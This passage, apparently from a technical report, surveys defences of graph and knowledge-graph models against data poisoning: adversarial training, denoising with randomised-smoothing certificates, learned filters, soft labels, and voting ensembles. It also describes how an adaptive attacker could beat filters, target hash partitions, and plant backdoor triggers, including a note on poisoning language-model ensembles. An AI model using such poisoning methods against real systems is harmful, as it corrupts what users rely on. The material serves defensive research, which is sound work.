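The flexible network and adversarial training each achieve little alone, but together they lose less than four points under attack. The last column comes from a smoothing certificate that takes a majority vote over random versions of the test graph, so the certificate too covers only edges added after training.

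The attack in the table could change at most a quarter as many edges as the test nodes have, and at most half the edges of any one node. The per-node limit rounds down, so the attacker could not change the edges of a node with only one. Without the per-node limit, the best model's accuracy under attack was 64.3%.

Gosch and colleagues argue for limiting the number of link changes per node, because an overall budget alone lets an attacker replace whole neighbourhoods. On the citation graph Cora-ML, 5% of the links is about 400 changes, while most papers have fewer than three links. When they trained GPRGNN on a small social network without the per-node limit, it learned to ignore the links almost completely. That model is very robust, but a defender could get the same effect from an MLP, which doesn't use links.

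The benefit carried over to other graphs, though sometimes with lower clean accuracy. On Wiki-CS, the same kind of attack cut a GCN's accuracy from 74.6% to 35.4% and an adversarially trained GPRGNN's from 73.3% to 62.8%. On Squirrel, a graph of Wikipedia pages whose links mostly join different classes, the adversarially trained GPRGNN fell only from 37.8% to 33.8%, but its clean accuracy was below the 42.0% of an ordinary GCN.

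A defender against poisoning has only the altered graph to start from, but adversarial training could still help. If the attacker changed Δ edges and the defender trains against every graph within Δ edge changes of the poisoned one, those graphs include the clean one, because undoing the attack takes Δ changes. An exact solution would therefore keep the training loss on the clean graph at or below the worst-case loss. This bound applies only to the labelled nodes, and in practice, training covers only the graphs that its own attack finds. Self-training weakens the argument further, because the first model would learn from the poisoned graph and pass on its mistakes.

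### "Adversarial" false examples

Embedding models learn by contrasting true triples with false ones, but randomly chosen false triples are often too easy. A model soon learns, for example, that Marie Curie did not live in Radium. Self-adversarial negative sampling, popularised by the embedding model RotatE, gives more weight to false triples that the current model scores highly. "Adversarial" here refers to the difficulty of the examples. The method is not a defence against poisoning, because the model still treats planted triples as true.

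The technique may even make deletions more harmful. In the TransE example from the start of the report, Warsaw scored −0.5, London −1.0 and Radium −5.0 as places where Marie Curie lived. If an attacker has deleted the Warsaw triple, all three can serve as false examples. With equal weights, each would get a third. Weights proportional to e raised to the score give Warsaw 62%, London 37% and Radium under 1%, so training penalises the deleted fact most.

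### Denoising the vectors

*Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* trains embedding models to tolerate small movements of their vectors. Song and colleagues add random Gaussian noise to the entity vectors during training and add a second term to the loss:

L = L_o + λ‖n − n̂‖².

L_o is the model's ordinary loss, n is the noise, n̂ is the model's estimate of it, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The estimate is the gradient of the triple's score with respect to the noisy head vector, the direction that raises the score fastest. The idea comes from score matching, a method for learning probability distributions. Around a true triple, the gradient should point from the noisy vector back to the clean one.

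The paper also proposes a certificate based on randomised smoothing. For a query such as (Marie Curie, livedIn, ?), the defender adds noise with standard deviation σ to the query 1,000 times and counts how often the right answer comes first. From the count, the defender calculates a lower limit p for the true probability, at 99.9% confidence. If p is above one half, the certified radius is

σΦ⁻¹(p),

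where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so the vector can move by any distance below 1.28σ, in any direction. With σ = 0.1, that is 0.128.

Because p is a lower bound, 900 correct answers out of 1,000 give a p of about 0.87, not 0.9, and a radius of about 1.1σ. Even if all 1,000 answers are correct, the radius is only about 2.5σ.

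The guarantee applies to the majority answer over noisy copies of the query, so a service must answer by vote to have it. Song and colleagues also apply it to the ordinary model without noise, arguing that the difference is negligible at high confidence. This is not valid, because more trials improve the estimate of p but do not make a single noiseless answer equal to the majority of noisy ones. If noisy copies give the wrong answer 10% of the time, some of those failures may lie well inside the radius.

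The table shows how denoising affects TuckER on FB15k-237. TuckER is a relative of DistMult that combines the three vectors through a shared set of learned weights.

| Measure | TuckER | TuckER with denoising |
|---|---|---|
| MRR, smaller noise | 0.255 | 0.294 |
| MRR, larger noise | 0.141 | 0.286 |
| Average certified radius | 0.520σ | 0.526σ |
| Certified accuracy | 25.3% | 25.3% |

Denoising doubled TuckER's MRR under the larger noise but left its certified accuracy unchanged. Certified accuracy is the share of test queries with a positive radius, meaning the noisy model answers them correctly more than half the time. The ranking tests multiply the noise by 2 or 5, but the certificate's definition does not, so TuckER may already cope with the certificate's noise without denoising. The certified accuracy of HousE, the other model tested, rose only slightly, from 26.3% to 26.6%.

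Song and colleagues published a revised version at the European Semantic Web Conference in May 2026. Its abstract again defines the certificate as a radius within which predictions stay the same, and lists noisy triples, drift and deliberate manipulation among the causes of disturbed vectors. *New publication at ESWC 2026* (2026), an announcement by one author's laboratory, the Bio-Ontology Research Group, distinguishes more clearly between errors in the data and changes made directly to the vectors at deployment, for example by quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer digits to save memory.

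### Why the radius does not cover planted triples

A certified radius for the embedding vectors would limit poisoning only if there were also a proven limit on how far a planted triple can move them. Retraining on one new triple can move any vector in the model, and no published result limits how far for ordinary embedding training.

A certificate for Marie Curie's vector also assumes that the candidates' vectors stay fixed, which was not true in the TransE example. The planted triple (Marie Curie, livedIn, London) put London ahead of Warsaw by moving London's vector, while Marie Curie's vector did not move. A certificate that allowed her vector to move by 0.128 would have been satisfied, even though the answer changed. A certificate for London's vector would not have helped either, because that vector moved by 0.9, or nine times σ.

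In ordinary networks, which have links but no relation types, some single-link changes can affect an embedding model far more than others. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness of Probabilistic Network Embedding for Link Prediction*, added or deleted one link at a time, retrained the model, and measured the change in its predicted link probabilities. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. In a network of 105 political books joined by 441 co-purchase links, the divergence was 16.91 for the most influential change and 0.033 for the least, a ratio of about 500. The influential changes tended to create or cut links between communities. In a smaller network, deleting one link also rotated the whole layout of vectors. A rotation can move every vector a long way without changing any prediction, so the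 distance vectors move is a poor measure of damage.

Chen and colleagues found a formula that estimates how changing a link would affect the model, without retraining it. On a network of 1,222 blogs, the formula took about a thousandth of a second per link, compared with 45 seconds for retraining, and ranked the changes in nearly the same order. An analyst can use these estimates to decide which links to protect. They do not bound the effect of a change, and Chen and colleagues leave certificates to future work.

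A model's tolerance of noisy vectors is also weak evidence that it tolerates false triples. In *Performance Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Approaches under Non-adversarial Attacks*, Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues (2024) perturbed triples and vectors separately in five models on five graphs. On the two small graphs, UMLS and Kinship, perturbing 1% or 2% of the vectors lowered MRR, while most models withstood far higher rates of altered triples. On the larger graphs, vector noise had a clear effect only from about 16%, while two models on FB15k-237 declined once 8% of triples were altered.

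On NELL-995-h100, a graph of facts extracted from the web, small numbers of false triples raised the MRR of four of the five models, probably by preventing them from fitting the training data too closely. Kapoor and colleagues altered triples at random within each training batch, so these results are weak evidence about attacks in which a false triple stays in the data throughout training.

### Removing suspect triples

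Filtering removes or down-weights suspect triples in the training data. A defender who could recognise every planted triple would not need a certified defence. The simplest filter trains a model on all the data, drops the triples with the lowest scores and trains again. Others give each triple a confidence score. CKRL gives a soft weight based on the triple and on longer paths between its two entities, and NoiGAN trains a second network to make a yes-or-no decision.

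Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, let a program learn which triples to keep. Each relation has its own small decision-maker, called an agent. The agent goes through that relation's triples one at a time and looks at the vectors of the relation, head and tail, together with the averages for the triples it has already kept. The embedding model then trains on the selection, and the agent receives the reward

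R = (average score of the kept triples) + α × (share of triples kept).

Without the second term, agents kept only a few high-scoring triples and threw away most of the true ones. In the multi-task version, agents for similar relations, such as "film produced by" and "film executive produced by", share part of what they learn.

The researchers made noisy data by replacing the head or tail of true triples with another entity that occurs in the same position for that relation, so a false nationality, for example, is still a country. The table gives MRR on FB15k-237 after they added 108,846 such triples, or 40% of the number of true ones.

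| Model | No filter | Lowest scores dropped | NoiGAN | Multi-task agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.192 | 0.195 | 0.199 | 0.226 |
| DistMult | 0.175 | 0.181 | 0.189 | 0.201 |
| ConvE | 0.212 | 0.219 | 0.229 | 0.244 |
| RotatE | 0.273 | 0.278 | 0.289 | 0.302 |

The learned filter restored all four models to roughly the accuracy they had without filtering when the training data contained a quarter as many false triples. Removing the lowest-scoring triples helped very little, presumably because a model that has trained on a false triple no longer gives it a low score.

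Sharing between agents helps only if relations resemble one another. Separate agents did better on WN18RR, whose 11 relations have little in common. With 20% noise, ConvE's MRR there was 0.394 without a filter, 0.395 with shared agents and 0.412 with separate ones. Confidence scores can also be too low for true triples and too high for false ones. NoiGAN rejected the true triple that Abraham Lincoln influenced Martin Luther King, and CKRL still gave the false claim that Mozart was Japanese a weight of 0.26.

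All these false triples are random, and an attacker could exploit a weakness in the reward. Suppose the training data list Paris, Warsaw and London as places where Marie Curie lived, that an attacker planted London, and that the three triples score −0.3, −0.5 and −0.1 respectively after training. The table gives the reward for α = 0.05, the value Zhang and colleagues chose for TransE on this graph.

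| Triples kept | Average score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| All three | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Paris and Warsaw | −0.40 | −0.37 |
| Paris and London | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| London only | −0.10 | −0.08 |

The correct selection gets the lowest reward of the four. A real relation has thousands of triples, so one query would hardly affect the total, but the error would be in the same direction. A filter that relies on the model's scores favours whatever the model has learned well, including a well-placed false triple. It may then delete true triples, which on sparse graphs does the damage the attacker wanted.

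Filters are more likely to work against untargeted additions. In the margin study by Memariani and colleagues, a model trained on clean data usually rated the most damaging additions as implausible. A defender with a set of trusted facts could train such a model and use it to check new triples. Zhang and colleagues also needed clean data, because they chose settings such as α using validation triples without added noise.

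### Softening the labels

A defender can assume that any triple might be false, without deciding which ones are. Many embedding models train with a target of 1 for each listed answer and 0 for every other entity. Label smoothing replaces these targets with, for example, 0.95 and 0.05. With a target of 1, training keeps raising the score, because no finite score gives a probability of exactly 1. With 0.95, training stops raising the score at ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. Label relaxation instead accepts any target within a set range.

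In *Link Prediction Under Non-targeted Attacks*, Memariani, Röder and colleagues (2025) compared seven soft-label methods with ordinary labels in 8,760 experiments, using six models and five graphs with up to 64% random noise. Some versions adjust the amount of smoothing during training, adding more when the model seems to be growing overconfident. Others search for the best fixed amount, which took 50 runs for each model and graph. The adaptive versions performed better and needed less computation.

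At least one soft-label method significantly beat ordinary labels in 41 of the team's 48 groups of results. Testing seven methods per group makes a false positive more likely, but at the 5% level chance alone would produce one in at most about a third of the groups. The benefit against random noise is therefore real, though the count does not measure its size or show that any single method works everywhere.

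The study did not cover targeted attacks, and the mechanism gives little reason to expect protection from them. A planted triple gets the same target of 0.95 as a true one. Smoothing stops the model from becoming very confident in London, the planted answer, but it limits confidence in Paris, the true answer, equally, and link prediction depends only on how the answers rank. The researchers leave structured errors, such as a text-extraction program repeatedly making the same mistake, to future work.

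### Attacks designed for the defence

The filters and soft labels were tested on noise that was not designed to defeat them. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) show how much that can matter in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*. They surveyed 49 published GNN defences, almost none of which had been tested against an attack tailored to the defence. They chose seven popular ones before running any experiments and designed poisoning and evasion attacks against each.

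One of the seven, Jaccard-GCN, removes edges between nodes whose features have too little in common. It measures similarity as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both papers. Two papers with 20 distinct words each and two words in common score 2/38, or about 0.05. The filter works well against an attack that links completely unrelated papers, but an attacker who knows about it can consider only edges that would pass. The team built a first working attack of this kind in about half an hour.

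SVD-GCN replaces the graph with a simplified version that keeps only the main patterns of connection, which tends to remove the edges added by one well-known attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues worked out which new edges would survive the simplification, many of them links to nodes that already had many neighbours. On Cora-ML, their attack reduced the defence's accuracy to below 24% by changing 2% of the edges.

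The team scored each defence by how far its accuracy exceeded an MLP's as the attack budget grew, up to the point where the MLP did better. For attacks on single nodes, it used the share of targeted nodes still classified correctly. Adapted attacks lowered these scores by 40% on average. Almost half of the defences did worse than an ordinary GCN with well-chosen settings, and most of the others made little difference. Soft-Median and GRAND, which trains on randomly altered features, kept some of their advantage, but less than their inventors had reported.

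Results also varied between datasets, as they did for R-GCN. GRAND did well on CiteSeer and less well on Cora-ML. Defenders therefore need to test a defence on their own graph, even if it has worked on another.

Mujkanovic and colleagues did not test adversarial training. The 2023 study by Gosch and colleagues partly fills this gap, because its attacks had full access to each trained model. Adversarially trained GPRGNN beat Soft-Median under these attacks, but they were evasion attacks rather than poisoning attacks. The filters and soft labels described here for embedding models have not been tested even this thoroughly. A fair test would let the attacker see the filter and choose triples that pass it, then retrain the whole system on the resulting data.

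Mujkanovic and colleagues also published their altered graphs as a quick check for new defences. A defence that fails on any of them is not robust. Passing is much weaker evidence of robustness, because SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection had left out the graphs made to attack it.

### The case for using them

These methods need only one model at prediction time and lose little or no accuracy on clean data. Adversarially trained GPRGNN was 1.7 points more accurate than an ordinary GCN on clean CiteSeer data, and Song and colleagues report a gain of about 0.4% from denoising on undisturbed vectors. Among the GNN defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked, the more accurate models also tended to be more robust.

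Some of these defences also work on graphs too large for exact certificates. Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN adversarially on the citation graph ogbn-arxiv, using less than 20 gigabytes of memory and about ten seconds per pass through the data. Earlier methods that considered every possible edge would have needed several terabytes of memory. After adversarial training, an attacker needed twice as many edge changes to push the model's accuracy below that of an MLP.

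The practical argument is even stronger for knowledge graphs, because a graph that software extracts from text may contain tens of thousands of errors, far more than a vote among embedding models could be certified to tolerate. Filters and soft labels reduce the damage from these errors, whether or not anyone planted them.

A defender can also use these methods inside a voting ensemble. The proof behind Deep Partition Aggregation allows any deterministic training method, so each base model could use soft labels, seeded noise or a filter without weakening the certificate, provided it used only its own partition and trusted data. Zhang and colleagues' agents would have to stop grouping similar relations with a TransE model trained on the whole graph, because a single planted triple could alter the groups in every partition. Soft labels need no such change. They are also the easiest of the three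 to try when a partition holds less than one triple per entity, which is too little evidence for filtering.

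## Checking a guarantee and counting its cost

A small bug in the training code can let one record reach every model in a voting ensemble, so a defender has to check the code as well as the mathematics.

### Six checks

1. Train on the same partition twice and compare the models. If they differ, a model can change its vote without any attack, and counting untouched partitions proves nothing. Chen and colleagues, in their 2022 study of bagging, fix every random seed for this reason. On a graphics processor that may not be enough, because some operations add numbers in whatever order they arrive, and rounding makes the total depend on that order. Message passing in a GNN often uses such additions.

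2. Change one record, rerun everything from the raw data and count the models that change. If the count exceeds d_h, the claimed limit on how many partitions one change can touch, the certificate is wrong. This test catches leaks that are easy to overlook in the code, such as a scaling constant computed from all the data. A low count is weaker evidence, since another record might do more. It makes sense to try awkward records, such as a node with hundreds of links or the only label of a rare class.

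3. List everything the hash reads and ask whether the attacker can alter it. In ST-GPA, Gosch and colleagues hash the features of the two papers that an edge joins. If an attacker could rewrite the features of a paper with 100 links, all 100 edges might move, and each move alters two partitions. One edit could then change up to 200 models.

4. Ask how the developers chose the settings. Gosch and colleagues took most of ST-GPA's training settings from earlier work, which is safe. They chose the number of partitions and the number of added edges by comparing certified accuracy for different values. The certificate holds for any values fixed in advance. But if a defender repeats the search after every update, using labels the attacker can flip, one flipped label could tip the choice and change every model. Because the team measured certified accuracy on the test nodes, the search may also make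 the published figures slightly optimistic.

5. Convert the attacker's likely actions into the certificate's unit. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, by Ghitu and Wicker, describes an ensemble of 500 language models that resists changes to 0.5% of its 50,000 training examples. For the median test case, an attacker would need at least 249 changes. But the paper's distance measure counts a removed example and an added one separately, so the guarantee covers only 124 rewritten examples.

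6. Work through a case small enough to try every attack, and compare the published figures with simple limits. Votes alone can never certify more than k/2 changes, and certified accuracy can never rise as the budget grows. This catches errors in the formula itself, which the other checks would miss.

The hash can also affect reproducibility, because if a defender sorts each partition by hash value, two records with the same value have no fixed order. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi replace the sum of pixel values with two randomly weighted sums, each taken modulo a prime just above 2⁴⁸. The chance that any two of their 1.28 million images share both values is about 10⁻¹⁷. Random weights also make it harder to aim a poisoned image at a chosen partition, but the certificate doesn't change because the proof already assumes the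 attacker can do this.

### Separate and collective certificates

Certified accuracy is usually calculated by certifying each test case separately and adding up the results. For each case, the defender checks whether any attack within the budget could change the prediction, and the worst attack may differ from case to case. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) points out that this in effect lets the attacker use the whole budget again on every test case, whereas a real attacker has to poison one training set that is used for all of them.

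Ooi's Imperial College London thesis, *Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning*, illustrates the difference with three models, three photographs and an attacker who can poison one model.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo 1 | Cat | Cat | Dog | Cat |
| Photo 2 | Cat | Dog | Dog | Dog |
| Photo 3 | Cat | Dog | Cat | Cat |

All three results are correct, each by two votes to one. Poisoning one model in the majority would overturn any of them, so certifying each photo separately guarantees none of them, and certified accuracy is 0%. But each model already votes for the wrong answer on one photo, so poisoning it cannot overturn that result. Photo 2 stays correct if model 1 is poisoned, photo 3 if model 2 is, and photo 1 if model 3 is. Poisoning any one model therefore leaves at least one result correct, and a collective certificate,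 which covers the test set as a whole, guarantees 33% accuracy.

The collective certificate does not guarantee the prediction for any particular photograph, because the attacker chooses which prediction survives. Guaranteeing a specific prediction requires a separate certificate.

Chen and colleagues derived the first collective certificate for bagging in general, including votes among disjoint partitions. Each model has a variable that equals 1 if the attacker poisons it and 0 otherwise. For disjoint partitions, the attack budget limits the number of poisoned models. In each test case, the winning class loses the votes of poisoned models that had chosen it, and a rival gains the votes of poisoned models that had not already chosen it. A solver then looks for the set of poisoned models that overturns the most predictions.

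This search is NP-hard, so the team also split the test set into groups, solved each group separately and added up the worst-case damage. The sum is an upper limit on the total damage, because no attack can harm a group more than the worst attack designed for that group alone. If each group contains only one test sample, the method gives the same result as the separate certificates.

The difference can be large when the budget is small. On Electricity, a two-class dataset with 10,000 test cases, the separate certificates left 142 predictions exposed to an attacker who could poison one of 20 models, but no single attack could change more than 85 of them. With larger budgets, one attack can change most of the exposed predictions, and the gap usually narrows. On Bank, another two-class dataset, the figures were 5,314 and 5,070 when the attacker could poison five of 20 models.

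For CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions, Chen and colleagues report the following certified accuracy.

| Insertions or deletions | Separate certificates | Whole test set at once | Test set in groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58.6% | 59.9% | 61.5% |
| 10 | 47.1% | 48.5% | 51.1% |

Solving the whole test set at once would give the tightest bound if the solver could finish. Here the solver reached its time limit and returned a looser bound than it did when solving the test set in groups.

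Ooi extends collective certificates to run-off elections and overlapping partitions, and reports larger gains. On CIFAR-10, again with 50 partitions, certifying images in groups of 400 raised ordinary DPA's certified accuracy for ten changes from 46.3% to 54.3%. Each group took about nine minutes to solve.

The sixth check shows that the program printed in the thesis cannot account for these gains. It counts a poisoned model as a changed vote on every photograph, even where that model already disagreed with the winner. In the three-photograph example it would certify 0%, not 33%. The main experiments use no information about how hard each model is to poison, and without it the printed program always gives the same answer as the separate certificates. The reported gains must come from a different rule in the code, which needs checking before anyone relies on them.

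Ooi's separate certificates do not depend on that program, and they do not show the puzzling 20-point jump that Rezaei and colleagues found when they averaged 32 models per partition instead of 16. Against the same 20 changes, Ooi obtained 27.4% with 16 models and 27.6% with 32.

Ghitu and Wicker's paper adapts collective certificates to generated text, but its program for keeping an answer unchanged includes only the runner-up as a rival. If classes A, B and C have three, two and two votes, and B counts as the runner-up, an attacker who poisons both models that chose B can move their votes to C, which then wins with four. A program that tracks only B would record no damage. A certificate for a single answer can leave out this case, because poisoning A's own voters is at least as effective. In a collective attack, however, the two models that chose B may be the best choice because poisoning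 them also damages other answers. The printed condition for which models the attacker can exploit is also the reverse of the one in the paper's proof, which may be a misprint.

### How close the proofs come to real attacks

A certificate is tight if some attack just beyond its budget would succeed. Collective counting removes one source of looseness. Another is the assumption that a single record can control a base model's output. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found this assumption much too pessimistic for image ensembles with few partitions.

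For graphs, the most direct evidence comes from an attack on ST-GPA. Gosch and colleagues used Meta-PGD, a published poisoning method, to choose edge changes that would harm a single GCN. They then trained an ensemble with 800 partitions on the altered graph, and its accuracy barely fell. This was a transfer attack, designed for one model and tried on another, and its design did not account for the hash or the vote, so the strongest possible attack could do far more damage. The ensemble's actual robustness is somewhere between the level the certificate guarantees and the level seen in this test, but nobody has measured it more precisely.

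An attacker adapting to the ensemble would start with the hash, because anyone who knows it and the features can compute the partition of every possible edge. Cora-ML has about 3.9 million pairs of papers, or nearly 5,000 candidate edges for each of 800 partitions. The attacker would pick a target paper, find the models that vote for its current class, work out which edges would change each model's vote, and use the budget on the models whose votes are easiest to change.

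The effect of an edge is hard to work out, because a gradient-based attack would have to trace that effect through the training of two networks and through the step that ranks and selects new edges. According to Gosch and colleagues, no established method can do this for an ensemble.

Brute force could measure part of the gap. In the version that splits labels, each label affects one model, so a tester can try a flip by retraining only that model. Cora-ML has 843 training labels, each with six possible wrong values, so testing every flip would take 5,058 runs. At 6.4 seconds per run, this would take about nine hours on one graphics processor. Each run would show the changed votes for all test nodes, so the tester would learn how often one flip actually changes a model's vote. Trying every possible added edge would take nearly three months on one processor at the fastest published setting,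 but the runs are independent, so many machines could share them.

On images, ensembles have resisted attacks far larger than their certificates cover. Wang and Feizi placed a black square on randomly chosen training images from ImageNet64×64 and labelled them all as one class. The attack succeeds when a test image with the same square is classified as that class. A vote among 16 models can certify at most eight changes.

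| Size of square (pixels) | Poisoned images | Success against one model | Success against 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| 16 × 16 | 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% |
| 1 × 1 | 1,281 | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| 1 × 1 | 3,843 | 80.9% | 2.1% |

Wang and Feizi attribute this to a model needing a certain number of poisoned examples to learn the trigger, whatever their share of the data. Each partition has the same share as the full dataset but far fewer poisoned images. This attack was not adaptive either, because it selected images at random, which spreads them evenly over all 16 partitions. An attacker who concentrated them in nine partitions could put almost twice as many in each and still control a majority.

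### Training and prediction costs

ST-GPA takes 6.4 seconds to train on one label partition of Cora-ML, so 80 partitions take about 8.5 minutes on one graphics processor. Each total below is the time per partition that Gosch and colleagues report for a GTX 1080 Ti, multiplied by a number of partitions. The partition counts for ogbn-arxiv are only illustrative.

| Graph | What the defender splits | Seconds per partition | Partitions | Total |
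|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | Labels | 6.4 | 80 | 8.5 minutes |
| PubMed | Labels | 2.7 | 500 | 23 minutes |
| ogbn-arxiv | Labels | 40.9 | 80 | 55 minutes |
| Cora-ML | Edges | 1.9 | 800 | 25 minutes |
| PubMed | Edges | 9.3 | 800 | 2.1 hours |
| ogbn-arxiv | Edges | 67.8 | 800 | 15 hours |

The edge timings apply when each model gains as many new edges as the original graph had. ST-GPA allows up to 20 times that number, which would add 23 million edges to each model for ogbn-arxiv.

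When the defender splits the labels among k models, every model still passes messages over the whole graph, so total training time grows in proportion to k. With image data, each model trains on only 1/k of the images, so the total work stays roughly constant. In both cases, the defender has to retrain only one model if someone corrects a label.

Prediction requires running k models instead of one. A node classifier can compute all its votes once after training and store the results, so later queries need only a lookup. The same could work for link prediction on a small graph such as FB15k-237, which has about 3.4 million possible tail queries. Storing ten answers to each would take about 34 million entries.

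When a model receives new inputs, the whole ensemble has to run on each one. With Ghitu and Wicker's 500 language models, one answer took about 150 seconds on a single graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model without fine-tuning. Running the models in parallel removes the delay but takes the same amount of computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but it reduced accuracy from 67% to 54% and the median number of changes an attacker would need from 249 to 163.

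Wang and Feizi reduce the computation by making each base model narrower. Computation in most layers of a neural network grows with the square of their width, so if the width is divided by √k, k models should need about as much computation as one full-width model. They tested this on ImageNet64×64, which has 1,000 classes.

| Models | Width | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images | Accuracy |
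|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 5.3 hours | 15 seconds | 52.5% |
| 4 | 64 | 3.3 hours | 32 seconds | 32.1% |
| 9 | 42 | 2.9 hours | 59 seconds | 23.6% |
| 16 | 32 | 2.9 hours | 119 seconds | 18.3% |

Training the ensembles took less time than training the single model. Prediction took longer, partly because computation in the final layer, which has 1,000 outputs, falls only in proportion to the width. Most of the loss of accuracy comes from dividing the data rather than from narrowing the networks, since a single model of width 64 trained on all the data reached 50.7%. ST-GPA cannot save computation by narrowing its networks in this way, because they have only eight hidden units, and dividing eight by √80 gives less than one.

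A defender can apply Wang and Feizi's rule for the largest usable k, which matches the ratio in the Lethal Dose Conjecture, without training a full ensemble. The defender trains one model on 1/k of the data and uses its accuracy as a conservative estimate of the ensemble's. With k = 4, one such model reached 24.0% accuracy and the ensemble reached 32.1%. However, the estimate can be far too low, as it would have been for MNIST with 3,000 partitions.

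### Choosing the number of partitions

Suppose a defender wants to protect a citation graph against an attacker who can reroute ten links. Each rerouted link counts as two changes, so the budget is 20. The defender trains ensembles of six sizes and measures their accuracy on 1,000 trusted validation nodes not used in training. All the figures here are invented.

| k | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, 20 changes | Certified accuracy, 100 changes |
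|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| 40 | 80% | 3% | 0% |
| 100 | 78% | 61% | 0% |
| 200 | 76% | 68% | 1% |
| 400 | 74% | 70% | 48% |
| 800 | 71% | 69% | 60% |

The number of partitions must be at least twice the budget, which rules out k = 20 despite its high clean accuracy. An ensemble of 40 just meets this requirement, but all 40 models must agree on the one class that wins every tie to reach a margin of 20, so certified accuracy is only 3%.

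Among the larger ensembles, the one with k = 400 has the highest certified accuracy, 70%. The structure-free baseline scores 66% on the same nodes, so the ensemble's guaranteed accuracy under attack is four percentage points higher. When there is no attack, the ensemble is eight points more accurate than the baseline.

The choice between 200 and 400 partitions is less clear. With 200, certified accuracy is two points lower, clean accuracy is two points higher, and training takes half as long. With 1,000 nodes, the standard error of each certified figure is about 1.5 points, so the advantage of k = 400 in certified accuracy could be chance. A defender who thinks an attack unlikely could reasonably choose 200. Either way, the defender should choose k before looking at the test nodes and keep the same value when retraining.

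If an attacker can reroute 50 links, the budget is 100 changes and k must be at least 200. The best ensemble then certifies 60%, below the baseline's 66%, so the defender should use the baseline. A better baseline could also change the decision for the smaller budget of 20 changes. If self-training on features alone raised the structure-free model from 66% to 71%, none of the six ensembles would offer a useful guarantee at that budget.
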